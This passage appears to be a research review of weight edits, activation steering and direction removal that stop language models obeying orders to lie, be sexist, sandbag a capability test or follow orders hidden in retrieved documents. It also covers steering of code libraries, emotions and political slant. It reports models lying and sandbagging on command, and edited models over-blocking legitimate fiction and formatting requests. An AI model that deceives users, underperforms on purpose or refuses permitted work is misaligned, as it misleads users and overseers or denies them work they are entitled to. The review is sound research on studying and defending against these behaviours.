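The researchers compared the edit with a system prompt that requires honesty and with activation steering at a single layer. The table gives honesty rates as percentages, averaged over three runs.

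| Model | LIARS' BENCH: unedited | Honest prompt | Steering | Edit | AI Liar: unedited | Honest prompt | Steering | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 27.7 | 26.6 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 79.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 51.1 | 69.1 | 53.8 | 72.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
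| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 66.5 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 81.7 |

After the edit, models ordered to lie still did not answer honestly on 6 to 28 per cent of LIARS' BENCH items and 10 to 22 per cent of AI Liar items, depending on the model. Llama changed most. On both benchmarks, it answered honestly on fewer than a third of items before the edit and on about nine in ten after it.

The paper's reported averages for LIARS' BENCH are 63.0 per cent for the unedited models, 77.4 with the honest prompt, 78.7 with steering and 84.9 with the edit. The rows above average 62.6, 78.4, 78.1 and 87.2, in the same order. The reported averages appear to include the smaller OLMo-2-1B in place of OLMo-2-7B, and the edit did worse on the smaller model. Over three runs with another judge, the edit's honest rate on that model was 3.4 points below the honest prompt's, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.1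 below to 0.3 above. The results for OLMo-2-7B also conflict. The edit is ahead of the honest prompt in the main results but behind it in a separate comparison of model sizes, with 60.3 per cent against 77.5. The OLMo figures are therefore poor evidence for preferring the edit to a prompt.

In the same three-run comparison on the other models, the edit beat the strongest alternative by 9.3 points on Phi-4-mini (interval 6.6 to 12.1), 7.0 on Falcon3-3B (4.2 to 9.9), 3.3 on Llama (0.3 to 6.4) and 1.5 on Qwen2.5-3B, where the interval starts at zero.

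Some of that lead comes from a more thorough search for the edit's settings. The researchers considered 30 combinations for the edit, 15 for steering and three wordings of the honest prompt, and widened some of the ranges after the first test runs. When they used the best single version of the paired prompts for every model, the average lead shrank to 1.8 points (−0.4 to 4.1) on LIARS' BENCH and disappeared on AI Liar. The improvement over the unedited models depends less on this choice, since that single version still gave an average honest rate of 82.5 per cent on LIARS' BENCH.

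The AI Liar grades also call for some caution. Pacchiardi and colleagues checked several hundred replies by hand and found automated grading accurate, but those replies came from models without this edit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that a keyword grader favoured their edit by about 30 points during development, until they added a judge.

To test whether any edit of this size would have the same effect, the researchers deleted a random selection of weights from OLMo-2-32B, equal in number to those in the real edit and approximately matched in magnitude. The random edit raised the honest rate on LIARS' BENCH from 27.5 to 37.8 per cent, compared with 69.8 for the real edit. On AI Liar it raised the rate from 22.1 to 26.4 per cent, compared with 52.7 for the real edit. The choice of weights therefore accounts for most of the gain. On this model, the largest OLMo, an honest prompt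 did better than the real edit on LIARS' BENCH, at 82.8 per cent, but reached only 28.6 per cent on AI Liar.

Another control used prompts that differed in wording but never asked for a falsehood. An edit built from these prompts changed the rate of lying by an average of 0.1 points over five models. Edits built from outright orders to lie cut the rate by 13.5 points, compared with 18.3 for requests for honest mistakes and 22.2 for requests for fiction. If the selected weights responded to an intention to deceive, orders to lie should have worked best. The weights seem to respond to being told to state something false, whatever the reason.

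### Orders to be sexist

The researchers built a separate edit for sexism from 25 questions about gender, pairing each with an order to answer in a demeaning, stereotyped way and an order to answer fairly. Few channels were 2.7 times as active under the sexist order as under the fair one, so they lowered this threshold for most models. They then tested the edit on 116 new items, with the order in the system prompt and the question in the user prompt. They used Qwen2.5-32B to judge whether each reply stated, endorsed or played along with sexist content.

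They also tried a fairness prompt, an extra line in the system prompt that forbids sexist content even if another instruction asks for it. The table gives the percentage of replies with sexist content.

| Model | Unedited | Steering | Fairness prompt | Edit | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
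| Falcon3-3B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 14.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 72.4 | 68.1 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2 | 59.5 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| Average | 57.9 | 50.9 | 30.2 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

About a quarter of the orders still worked on the edited models. Many orders had also failed on the unedited models, so a fairer measure may be the share of the original compliance that survived the edit. That share was 42 per cent on average, 39 per cent on Llama and 67 per cent on OLMo-2-1B.

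The edit outperformed the fairness prompt by 5.9 points on average, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.2. OLMo-2-1B is the only model that shows a clear lead when considered alone, at 13.8 points (4.3 to 23.3). For a developer who controls the system prompt, the one-line fairness prompt therefore works nearly as well as the edit on most of these models.

Combining the edit and the prompt works considerably better than using either alone. On every model, the combination produced fewer sexist replies than the edit alone, by 3.4 to 27.6 points, and all five intervals exclude zero. It also beat the prompt alone on every model, though on Falcon3-3B the interval just includes zero. On Llama, 38 of the 116 orders succeeded against the edit alone and 44 against the prompt alone, and 19 orders were in both groups. If the combination had blocked only what the edit or the prompt could block alone, all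 19 would have succeeded against it, but only six did.

The log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues offers one explanation, in which the edit and the prompt each have a moderate effect against the order and these effects add up. Llama's unedited rate of 84.5 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 1.7. The edit alone lowers the log-odds by 2.4 and the prompt alone by 2.2, so together they should lower them to −2.9, a rate of 5.2 per cent, which is the rate observed. The same calculation predicts 0.9 per cent for Phi-4-mini, 7.7 for Falcon3-3B, 36.9 for OLMo-2-1B and 2.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. The predictions for Falcon and Qwen are too low, but not far off given that the calculation treats all 116 items as alike.

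The sum fails for lying, however. It predicts an honest rate of about 97 per cent on LIARS' BENCH for Llama with both the edit and the honest prompt, but adding the prompt to the edited model made no detectable difference (−1.1 points, −4.6 to +2.3). The edit and the prompt may block largely the same orders to lie, so we can't assume that the two always reinforce each other.

### How human raters saw the replies

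Human raters found that the edit reduced sexism less than the automated judge did. Four raters assessed 120 replies, 40 from each of three conditions, without knowing which model or method had produced them. After the researchers weighted the results to match the full test set, the raters found sexist content in 53 per cent of replies from the unedited models, 48 per cent with the fairness prompt and 38 per cent with the edit. On the same replies, the judge's figures were 55, 30 and 26 per cent.

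The researchers conclude that the edit's lead over the fairness prompt is, if anything, larger than the judge's ratings showed. But the edit's own effect is about half as large by the human ratings, a fall of 15 points instead of the judge's 29. The sample is small, with intervals of about 15 to 20 points either way, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Still, more than a quarter of the orders may have succeeded.

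Broken replies don't seem to explain why the edited models' output is less sexist. Raters scored the edited models' replies 3.45 out of 5 for being fair and useful, compared with 3.12 with the fairness prompt and 2.75 for the unedited models. They marked eight of the 40 edited replies as refused or broken, compared with 12 with the prompt and 19 for the unedited models.

On lying, the raters and GPT-5.6 agreed about the edited models to within the margin of error. But GPT-5.6 rated steered replies 25 points more honest than the raters did, and replies under the honest prompt 28 points more honest, mostly because it counted hedged answers as honest. The researchers oversampled replies on which their two automated judges disagreed, so these gaps can't simply be subtracted from the benchmark results, but they suggest that the honest prompt's scores are somewhat too high.

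### Changing the form of the order

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues state in their abstract that changing or deleting instructions in the prompt "cannot undo the weight modification". A different prompt might still undo the effect on behaviour, and they test this in several ways.

The largest of these tests used 1,302 general-knowledge facts in seven formats. Three formats placed the order to lie in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document. Another three required a multiple-choice answer, a single word or a whole paragraph. The seventh was a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given a false answer and the user asked again. For each format, the researchers built an edit from 200 pairs of prompts and tested it on all seven. The table gives the percentage of honest answers. Its single-turn figures exclude tests in the format used to build the edit.

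| Model | Single turn: unedited | Edit | Conversation with a false answer: unedited | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9 | 94.6 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 97.0 | 21.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3 | 97.9 | 60.7 | 86.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 58.4 | 51.3 |

Moving the order to lie or changing the type of answer hardly made the edited models more likely to obey it. Across all pairings of different single-turn formats, the lowest honest rate on any edited model was 80.9 per cent. Steering was less dependable. Its honest rate averaged 83.4 per cent and fell as low as 15.4, while the edit averaged 95.8.

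However, once the conversation contained a false answer, the edited versions of Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B were no longer more honest than the unedited ones.

Where the edit acts may explain this. On three models, editing only the first 13 to 16 layers, about half the network, produced 95 per cent of the improvement. Edits built from activity during the false answer instead of the prompt produced at most a fifth of the gain on Llama and none on Phi-4-mini or Falcon3-3B. The researchers conclude that the important weights act while the model reads the order. If the conversation already contains a lie, a model can repeat it without relying on the order. That would explain the failures, but not why Llama and Qwen2.5-7B resisted so well.

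The researchers built the edit from English prompts, but they also tested it with the LIARS' BENCH orders translated into Spanish and Chinese. The edited models' honest rate dropped by at most 7.3 points, and on Phi-4-mini it rose slightly. On Qwen2.5-3B, the English honest prompt did about 3 points better than the edit under either translation, so the edit may depend partly on language.

In another test, they inserted four earlier exchanges in which the model had lied about other statements. The honest rate fell by 6.9 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 4.2 on Falcon3-3B, and rose slightly on the other three models. This is a weak test because four examples are few; Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128. The researchers also didn't search automatically for text that defeats the edit, whereas Xie and colleagues did so for forgotten facts. The measured failure rates therefore cover ordinary orders and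 a few variations, and a determined user could probably defeat the edit more often.

On a set of orders hidden in retrieved documents, the edit beat the comparison method by 7.2 points on average (5.3 to 9.1). When the system prompt told models to fail a capability test on purpose, the edit reduced the behaviour but was not clearly better than the comparison method. Llama's rate of honest answers rose from 38.0 to 67.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 33.8 to 87.2 per cent.

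### What else the edit blocks

People have good reasons to ask for false statements, for instance in a story. The researchers wrote 150 such requests, 50 each for fiction, role-play and counterfactual assumptions. After the edit, Llama's compliance fell from 96.7 to 68.0 per cent overall, and from 98 to 54 per cent on role-play requests. Overall compliance fell by 12 percentage points on Falcon3-3B, 10 on Phi-4-mini and 8 on Qwen2.5-3B, but rose by 4 on OLMo-2-1B. The edited models seldom refused. When they did not comply, they usually wrote something but corrected the false claim or had the character admit that it was false.

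This is unsurprising given how the researchers built the Llama edit. The version of the paired prompts that worked best for Llama on LIARS' BENCH asked for wrong answers in a fictional scenario, so an edit selected to weaken the response to such requests is likely to interfere with real requests for fiction. Including legitimate fiction among the prompts that the edit should leave alone might help, and the researchers suggest richer reference prompts as a next step.

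The edit had little effect on lies that nobody ordered. In some LIARS' BENCH items, honesty has bad consequences but nobody asks for a lie. On these, Llama lied in 4.4 per cent of cases before the edit and 5.4 per cent after. The edit also made no consistent difference on MASK, another benchmark, which includes situations that give a model an incentive to lie. So the edit makes models less obedient to a certain kind of order without making them more honest in general.

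The researchers built Llama's sexism edit without any prompts about lying, yet it raised the honest rate when the model was ordered to lie, from 37.9 to 74.7 per cent on LIARS' BENCH and from 27.8 to 76.3 per cent on AI Liar. They infer that part of what the edit removes is shared machinery for following orders to produce content the model would otherwise avoid.

The edited models also followed some harmless orders less often. After the sexism edit, the share of orders about style, such as talking like a pirate, that Llama followed fell from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. On Qwen2.5-3B it fell from 87.5 to 66.7 per cent. Each figure is based on only 24 orders. A larger test of the lying edit used 541 prompts that set checkable rules for the format of the answer. Scores fell by 6.2 points on average and by 12.0 points on Phi-4-mini.

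The lying edit also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam, by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. In a harsher test, the researchers took only the exam questions that the unedited model had answered correctly and sampled new answers from both versions. Llama's accuracy was 92.4 per cent without the edit and 60.5 with it. The three limits for choosing settings hadn't prevented this loss, because none applied to accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers then capped the loss in MMLU accuracy at 5 points and chose the settings again for every method. The edit still did better on average than the alternatives on both benchmarks.

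## Emotions and programming languages requested against a direction

Orders to lie often failed even on unedited models, probably because training makes models less likely to obey them. Training doesn't discourage writing C++ or a sad story in the same way, so if a model fails to write one when asked, the intervention is the likely cause. Two studies from 2026 use harmless requests like these. One adds a direction partway through the model as it runs, and the other removes a direction after the last layer. A third study removes a direction from the weights without asking for the behaviour, and it helps explain why removal can have so little effect.

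### Asking for one library while steering towards another

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) covers CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five pairs of alternatives: the languages Python and C++, the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, the C++ libraries STL and Boost, the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn, and the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy.

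For each pair, they computed the difference in means, v, between prompts that call for one side and prompts that call for the other. Steering adds αv to the residual stream at one layer for every token. They chose the layer using half of the prompts and tested on the other half, which left 50 prompts per condition for most pairs. They used another model, Qwen3-32B, to classify which side each piece of code belonged to.

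When a prompt named neither option, the unsteered models mostly wrote Python and used NumPy, and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering changed these choices in all three models, with almost complete control over CodeGemma and a weaker, less consistent effect on Llama.

The researchers then explicitly asked for one option in a pair while steering towards the other. The paper charts how often the model produced each option but describes the results only in words. Steering towards PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL or NumPy often overrode the request. Steering towards Boost, Seaborn or CuPy had a weaker and less consistent effect. Qwen showed the strongest effect and the largest difference between common and rare targets, while Llama showed the same pattern more moderately. PyTorch and TensorFlow are the only pair in which both options are listed as successful targets, so steering could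 override a request for either one.

Because v is the average activation for PyTorch prompts minus the average for TensorFlow prompts, adding it at α = 1 replaces the average effect of a TensorFlow request at that layer with that of a PyTorch request. Recording how often the model still follows the TensorFlow request at each value of α would measure the request's strength in units of α. Rahman and colleagues varied α only for Matplotlib and Seaborn on CodeGemma, and without an opposing request. Raising α from 1 to 4.5 made the model use the target library more often, but it also produced more repetitive or unfinished code.

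### Why common libraries are easier targets

The models' defaults could explain much of the difference. The default favours NumPy, so it helps steering towards NumPy overcome a request for CuPy, while steering towards CuPy has to overcome both the default and a request for NumPy. If, in the log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues, the default favours NumPy by 3, a request is worth 3 and steering is worth 4, then steering towards NumPy succeeds 98 per cent of the time (3 − 3 + 4 = 4) and steering towards CuPy 12 per cent (−3 − 3 + 4 = −2). These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare library can be harder to steer towards even when its direction is just as strong.

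Models may also know less about rare libraries. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with plain prompts for 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which need specific knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but struggles to supply knowledge that the context hasn't activated. Using Boost correctly also takes specific knowledge, though they didn't test code.

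*That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied conflicts between a model's training and its prompt. On several tasks, including a code task, steering succeeded more often when it pushed towards what the model had learned in training. The paper suggests that such material is common in training data. Success was modest, however. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model on code with a method fitted to general questions had an overall success rate of 0.126.

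A stronger push should produce working CuPy code if the default is the obstacle, but more attempts at CuPy that don't run if knowledge is missing. Rahman and colleagues' judge identified the library without fully assessing whether the code was correct, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

A model may follow the steering at the start of a reply but return to the request later. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the task in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the task while the steering was still on. This happened in only 3.8 per cent of cases, and less often in smaller models. Switching off 26 internal features associated with staying on topic reduced repeated attempts by 25 per cent, so the recovery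 seems to depend partly on those features.

### Asking for an emotion after removing its direction

The emotion experiments remove what the prompt asks for instead of adding something that competes with it. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for short stories on 40 topics. Each prompt said that the main character should feel happy, sad, angry or afraid. As the model wrote, they removed the direction for that emotion from the residual stream after the last layer. This is activation steering by projection, which leaves the weights unchanged.

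They computed each direction from 120 stories that imply the emotion without naming it, compared with stories about the other three emotions. They then measured how often words for the emotion appeared in the new stories, and used Qwen3-8B to judge which emotion the main character felt most strongly.

With full removal, emotion words fell by 17 per cent on average, but the share of stories judged to show the requested emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Each combination of model, emotion and method had 40 stories, so 2.9 points is little more than one story per combination. The judge also labelled only 65.6 per cent of 160 test stories correctly, and tended to confuse happy with proud and afraid with nervous. Its errors could hide a small effect, but probably not the disappearance of the emotion from most stories.

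Every prompt in the removal test asked for the emotion, so the result shows that the emotion still appeared when requested, but not how much the request contributed. Measuring that contribution would also have required prompts that produce emotional stories without asking for emotion.

### Plain and centred removal

Plain removal is the usual projection at strength a, with d taken from the difference in means. But vectors after the last layer cluster around a shared direction, m, rather than around zero, whatever the text is about. If d overlaps with m, removing d also alters ordinary text.

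Take m = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose ordinary text gives h = (10, 0) while sad text gives (13, 4). Plain removal turns both into (6.4, −4.8). It erases the difference between them, but it also moves ordinary text a long way from where it started. Centred removal first takes the shared part out of d and rescales the rest to length 1:

d_c = (d − (d·m)m) / ‖d − (d·m)m‖

Here d_c = (0, 1). Removing it leaves ordinary text unchanged at (10, 0) and moves sad text to (13, 0), so the two still differ by 3 along m.

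The overlap in this example, d·m = 0.6, is larger than any that Dang and Ngo found for emotions, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.37 over eight models and four emotions. Centring still clearly reduced unintended changes on Gemma-2-9B. Plain removal substantially changed 54 to 66 per cent of answers to unrelated requests, depending on the emotion, while centred removal changed 32 to 36 per cent.

At a = 1 the component along the direction is already zero. At a = 2 it has its original size but the opposite sign, and at a = 3 it has the opposite sign and twice its original size. Settings above 1 therefore push the model away from the emotion rather than removing it more thoroughly. The table gives averages over the three models for happy, sad and afraid. Its last two columns show the percentage of stories that collapsed into repetition in the worst combination of model and emotion.

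| Strength a | Emotion words, plain | Emotion words, centred | Judged emotion, plain | Judged emotion, centred | Collapse, plain | Collapse, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −24% | −1.1 points | −3.6 points | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −26% | −43% | −10.6 points | −10.8 points | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +470% | −60% | −21.4 points | −19.2 points | 55 | 5 |

The rise of 470 per cent comes from Gemma-2-9B, which began to repeat emotion words in a loop. Centred removal avoided most of this repetition, and at a = 3 it cut emotion words by 60 per cent. But judged emotion fell by only 19 points, and the intervention substantially changed 53 to 62 per cent of answers to unrelated requests. Much of the requested emotion therefore remained even when the intervention was strong enough to disrupt unrelated answers.

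Anger was harder still to suppress. The angry stories contained much shouted dialogue, and the direction for anger mainly raised the scores of closing quotation marks combined with question or exclamation marks. When the researchers removed it, the models wrote less dialogue and expressed the anger in the narration instead. At a = 3 with centred removal, the share of stories judged angry fell from 90 to 88 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 90 to 85 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, and stayed at 75 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen, the frequency of words for anger rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per 100 words.

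### Does the last layer come too late?

After the last layer, the stream goes only through a final normalisation and an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Let U be that matrix combined with the normalisation's gains, and r the number by which the normalisation divides. After removal, the scores are

scores = [Uh − a(d·h)Ud] / r

Ud is a fixed list with one number per token, so the intervention can only subtract a multiple of that list from the token scores. For happiness, this mainly lowers the scores of words such as "joyful" and "delighted", and for sadness, words such as "melancholy" and "loneliness". Dang and Ngo always select the highest-scoring token. Under that rule, building the removal into the output matrix would produce the same text, so the result also applies to a weight edit confined to that matrix.

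No other layer takes the altered vector as input, at the current token or at later ones, so the removal affects the rest of the story only through the tokens it changes. In a check on stories with the relevant emotion, full centred removal changed the highest-scoring token at only 5 to 15 per cent of positions. If the earlier layers are producing a story about a funeral, the model can lose the word "melancholy" and still write a sad story.

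Other work suggests that models represent emotions well before the last layer. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) selected the layers where directions separated emotions most consistently on two datasets, which were layer 14 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, the selection rule excluded the outermost layers, and even if researchers can read an emotion at a layer, the model may not use it there.

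Lateness is therefore a plausible explanation, but it has not been established. Dang and Ngo emphasise a different one, that emotional tone is spread over a whole text, whereas removing a single direction works best on behaviours that depend on a few tokens. They also derive a limit on what stronger removal can achieve. If emotional text has only a small component along every direction that spares ordinary text, raising the removal strength a increases the damage to other text in the same proportion as the effect on the emotion. Removing the direction at a middle layer as well as at the last, with the same story prompts, would help separate the two explanations. If the emotion remained in both cases, lateness could not be the whole reason.

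### A direction removed from the weights

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) removed a direction much more thoroughly. They studied 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and compared sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with controls such as fear, bodily sensations and neutral statements. After some filtering, the difference in means gave a "pain" direction for each model. *The Pain Axis* leaves open whether any model feels pain, but the answer doesn't affect the comparison here.

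Adding the direction was enough to change what the models wrote. The researchers used 50 neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:". Without steering, the replies contained no distress. As steering grew stronger, all 25 models went from expressing discomfort to calling themselves worthless or a failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense.

The layer mattered here too. The researchers had taken the direction from a late layer, but there v was only about a tenth as long as the stream's vector, too small to have an effect. They therefore added it at an earlier layer, where it was about 0.6 times as long as the stream's.

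To remove the direction, they fully projected it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and confirmed that the component along it was zero at every layer during generation. They then gave the edited models 100 conversations in which a user manipulates, insults or dismisses the model. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before the edit.

The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model in the study. After the edit, it sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke, answering "You think nothing. You feel nothing" with "That's a good one!" It gave no such replies out of 100 before the edit, and none after removing a fear, negative-emotion or random direction. Removing one version of the pain direction produced six such replies, removing another produced 17, and removing both produced 26. The edit therefore changed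 this model's behaviour in a specific way, though not by removing distress.

Tagliabue and colleagues point out that the unedited models hadn't expressed distress either. Most agreed with the user or said that an AI has no human feelings, so there was little for the edit to remove. The prompts also didn't ask for expressions of pain, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether user instructions can override the edit. A better test would be to ask the edited models for a monologue by a grieving character, or to use other prompts that make the original models express distress.

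### Enough to cause a behaviour, but not needed for it

Steering by addition tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, that is, whether adding the direction makes the behaviour appear. A projection edit removes the direction, so it suppresses the behaviour only if the direction is necessary for it.

A direction can be sufficient without being necessary when several directions can each produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model writes sadly whenever the sum of two components exceeds 2. Both are 0 on a neutral prompt, so adding 3 to the first produces sad text. A request for a sad story raises both to 3, so removing the first leaves a sum of 3 and the story is still sad. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this redundancy as a reason to test features by steering, since removing one of several such directions understates its role, but also cautions that steering puts a model in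 states it doesn't normally enter. Strong steering may therefore cause a behaviour through a mechanism that is never involved in ordinary requests.

Some directions come closer to having both properties. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing one direction prevented more than half of the derailed replies, and adding it produced such replies. Unlike in the pain experiment, the behaviour was present before the removal. The researchers also removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. Some replies still derailed, so this direction wasn't strictly necessary.

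Successful steering is therefore a poor reason to expect a request to fail after a weight edit, because it can't rule out the alternative routes described earlier.

### Where the request meets the intervention

A request is part of the prompt, so each layer can use it again through attention at each new token. The request's apparent strength depends on how much of that computation the intervention can affect and on whether the intervention adds or removes something.

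In the code experiments, the added vector influences every later layer and keeps pushing towards the other library, and the request often fails to outweigh it. Removing a direction at a = 1 adds no opposing push. If the removal is applied after the last layer, it leaves the earlier layers' response to the request intact and changes only the choice of words. A full projection edit removes one direction throughout the model, but the request can still act through any others that carry the behaviour.

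The same wording could therefore appear less effective against added steering than against late removal. Requests for NumPy and CuPy use the NumPy–CuPy direction with opposite signs, so removing it should make the model less responsive to both. The choice would then depend on the model's defaults and any other directions that carry the request, so removal would not have the same effect as steering towards NumPy. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this.

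The result also depends on how emotion is measured. A measure based on vocabulary alone would have suggested that centred removal at its greatest strength suppressed more than half of the emotion. A test of whether an edit has removed flattery or a political leaning could mislead in the same way if it counts tell-tale words and ignores what the whole reply conveys.

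## Political leaning and requests for neutrality

When a user asks an edited model for neutrality, the request and the edit should both discourage it from taking a political side. If it takes a side anyway, the edit has not fully suppressed its political leaning.

No published study seems to have removed a political stance from a model's weights and then asked the edited model to be neutral. Two studies come close. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes steering activations away from political bias, but it scores the results with keyword lists, which it acknowledges may miss subtle slant. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers labelled with four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then gives it the label "UNBIASED". This teaches the model several slants instead of removing one. The remaining evidence comes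 from steering, retraining and neutrality on non-political topics, so it bears only indirectly on weight edits.

### Three meanings of neutral

A user who wants neutrality may want any of three things. Asked whether abortion should be legal, a model that gives no opinion can stop after saying that people disagree. A model that presents both sides has to argue for each. A model that describes without framing has to explain the law in words that neither side would call loaded, and needn't argue at all. (An instruction to ignore the user's opinion is different again, because it concerns the user's stance and not the model's.)

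An edit could help a model with one of these requests and harm it on another. For example, a model that has lost the ability to argue for the left can still decline to give an opinion, but its account of both sides will be lopsided. Different standards can also give opposite verdicts on the same refusal. Under the expert rules in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), neutrality depends on both the prompt and the reply, so a model is neutral if it argues one side on request but not if it refuses. A test of suppression would score that refusal as a success.

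*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses a standard of neutrality close to description without framing. Language models judged encyclopedia articles using a prompt that defined neutrality based on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, the models almost always reported the same direction of bias as before. The models therefore seem to apply a fairly stable standard of neutrality when they judge a text. The test doesn't show whether the wording of a request matters as little when they write one.

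Presenting both sides is the approach with the best evidence from human studies, though all of it comes from unedited models. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate replies to questions on 20 disputed issues and to give their own position on each issue. The default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from liberals on average, while Grok's did not. When replies presented both sides, average approval differed by less than 5 per cent between people on opposite sides of an issue. Approval of these replies was less than 10 per cent lower than approval of one-sided replies that agreed with the reader.

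GPT 5.4 wrote all the two-sided replies, following strict instructions to give each side one short paragraph and close with a sentence about trade-offs. The result shows that a detailed request for both sides can work well on a strong model. It is weaker evidence of how well a bare "be neutral" works, and no evidence of how an edited model would respond.

### Requests for a slant, before and after retraining

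In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) tested how models responded to requests for a stance before and after retraining. They had five open models summarise transcripts of 100 videos of US Congress debates. Some prompts asked for a plain summary, and others used liberal or conservative language to draw out a slanted one. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each summary's neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

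The researchers tried two remedies. The first added instructions to set aside the requested ideology, list the arguments for and against, and summarise neutrally. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. This training changed the weights by adding small matrices to them, without removing any particular direction.

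| Model | Plain request | Slanted request | Slanted request with neutrality instructions | Slanted request after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 4.86 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

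The paper's text gives the average for slanted requests as 2.14, but the scores for the five models average 1.72. By either figure, the slanted requests had a large effect, and both remedies reversed most of it. A neutrality instruction in the prompt did about as well as changing the weights, except on Qwen3.5-9B, where it did much better. The researchers didn't report what the retrained models wrote when asked for a plain summary or when given the neutrality instruction. They also left checks by human raters to future work.

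### Removing a partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, removed a partisan direction from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the model ran, leaving the weights unchanged. She recorded the model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and, at each of the 32 layers, trained a simple classifier to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. She used the layer 18 classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction. A randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher along this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for a difference in means at the same layer.

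Tam chose layer 18 because the direction was stable there and enough layers followed for a change to affect the text. She tested the intervention by having the model complete 150 sentence openings about contested issues. None of the published openings contains a request for a stance or for neutrality. The paper includes completions for five of them.

| Opening | Completion after removal | Framing |
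|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate, followed by biographical facts | Neutral |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but raise employers' costs | Both sides |
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patients and doctors | Right |
| Repealing Obamacare would | lead to a public health crisis | Left |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for American democracy | Disputable |

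Tam classes the completion about the Supreme Court as left-leaning. This is hard to accept because the completion criticises adding justices, an idea supported mainly by Democrats. Steering towards either party also produced criticism of the idea, so we learn little about the direction from this prompt. On health care, steering to the right unexpectedly still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare.

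These examples can't show how often removal makes text neutral. Even if the five openings were a random sample, two neutral results out of five would be compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 85 per cent. The paper also doesn't print the unaltered model's completions alongside them. If that model already wrote neutral text 40 per cent of the time, an intervention with no effect would still produce exactly two neutral completions out of five about a third of the time.

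Tam offers three explanations for the leanings that remain. The model may have a general lean to the left spread through its weights. Partisanship may occupy more dimensions than the one she removed. Or later layers may restore the signal removed at layer 18. A projection edit on every matrix would address only the third possibility. The right-leaning answer on Medicare shows that a general lean to the left can't explain all of the remaining leanings.

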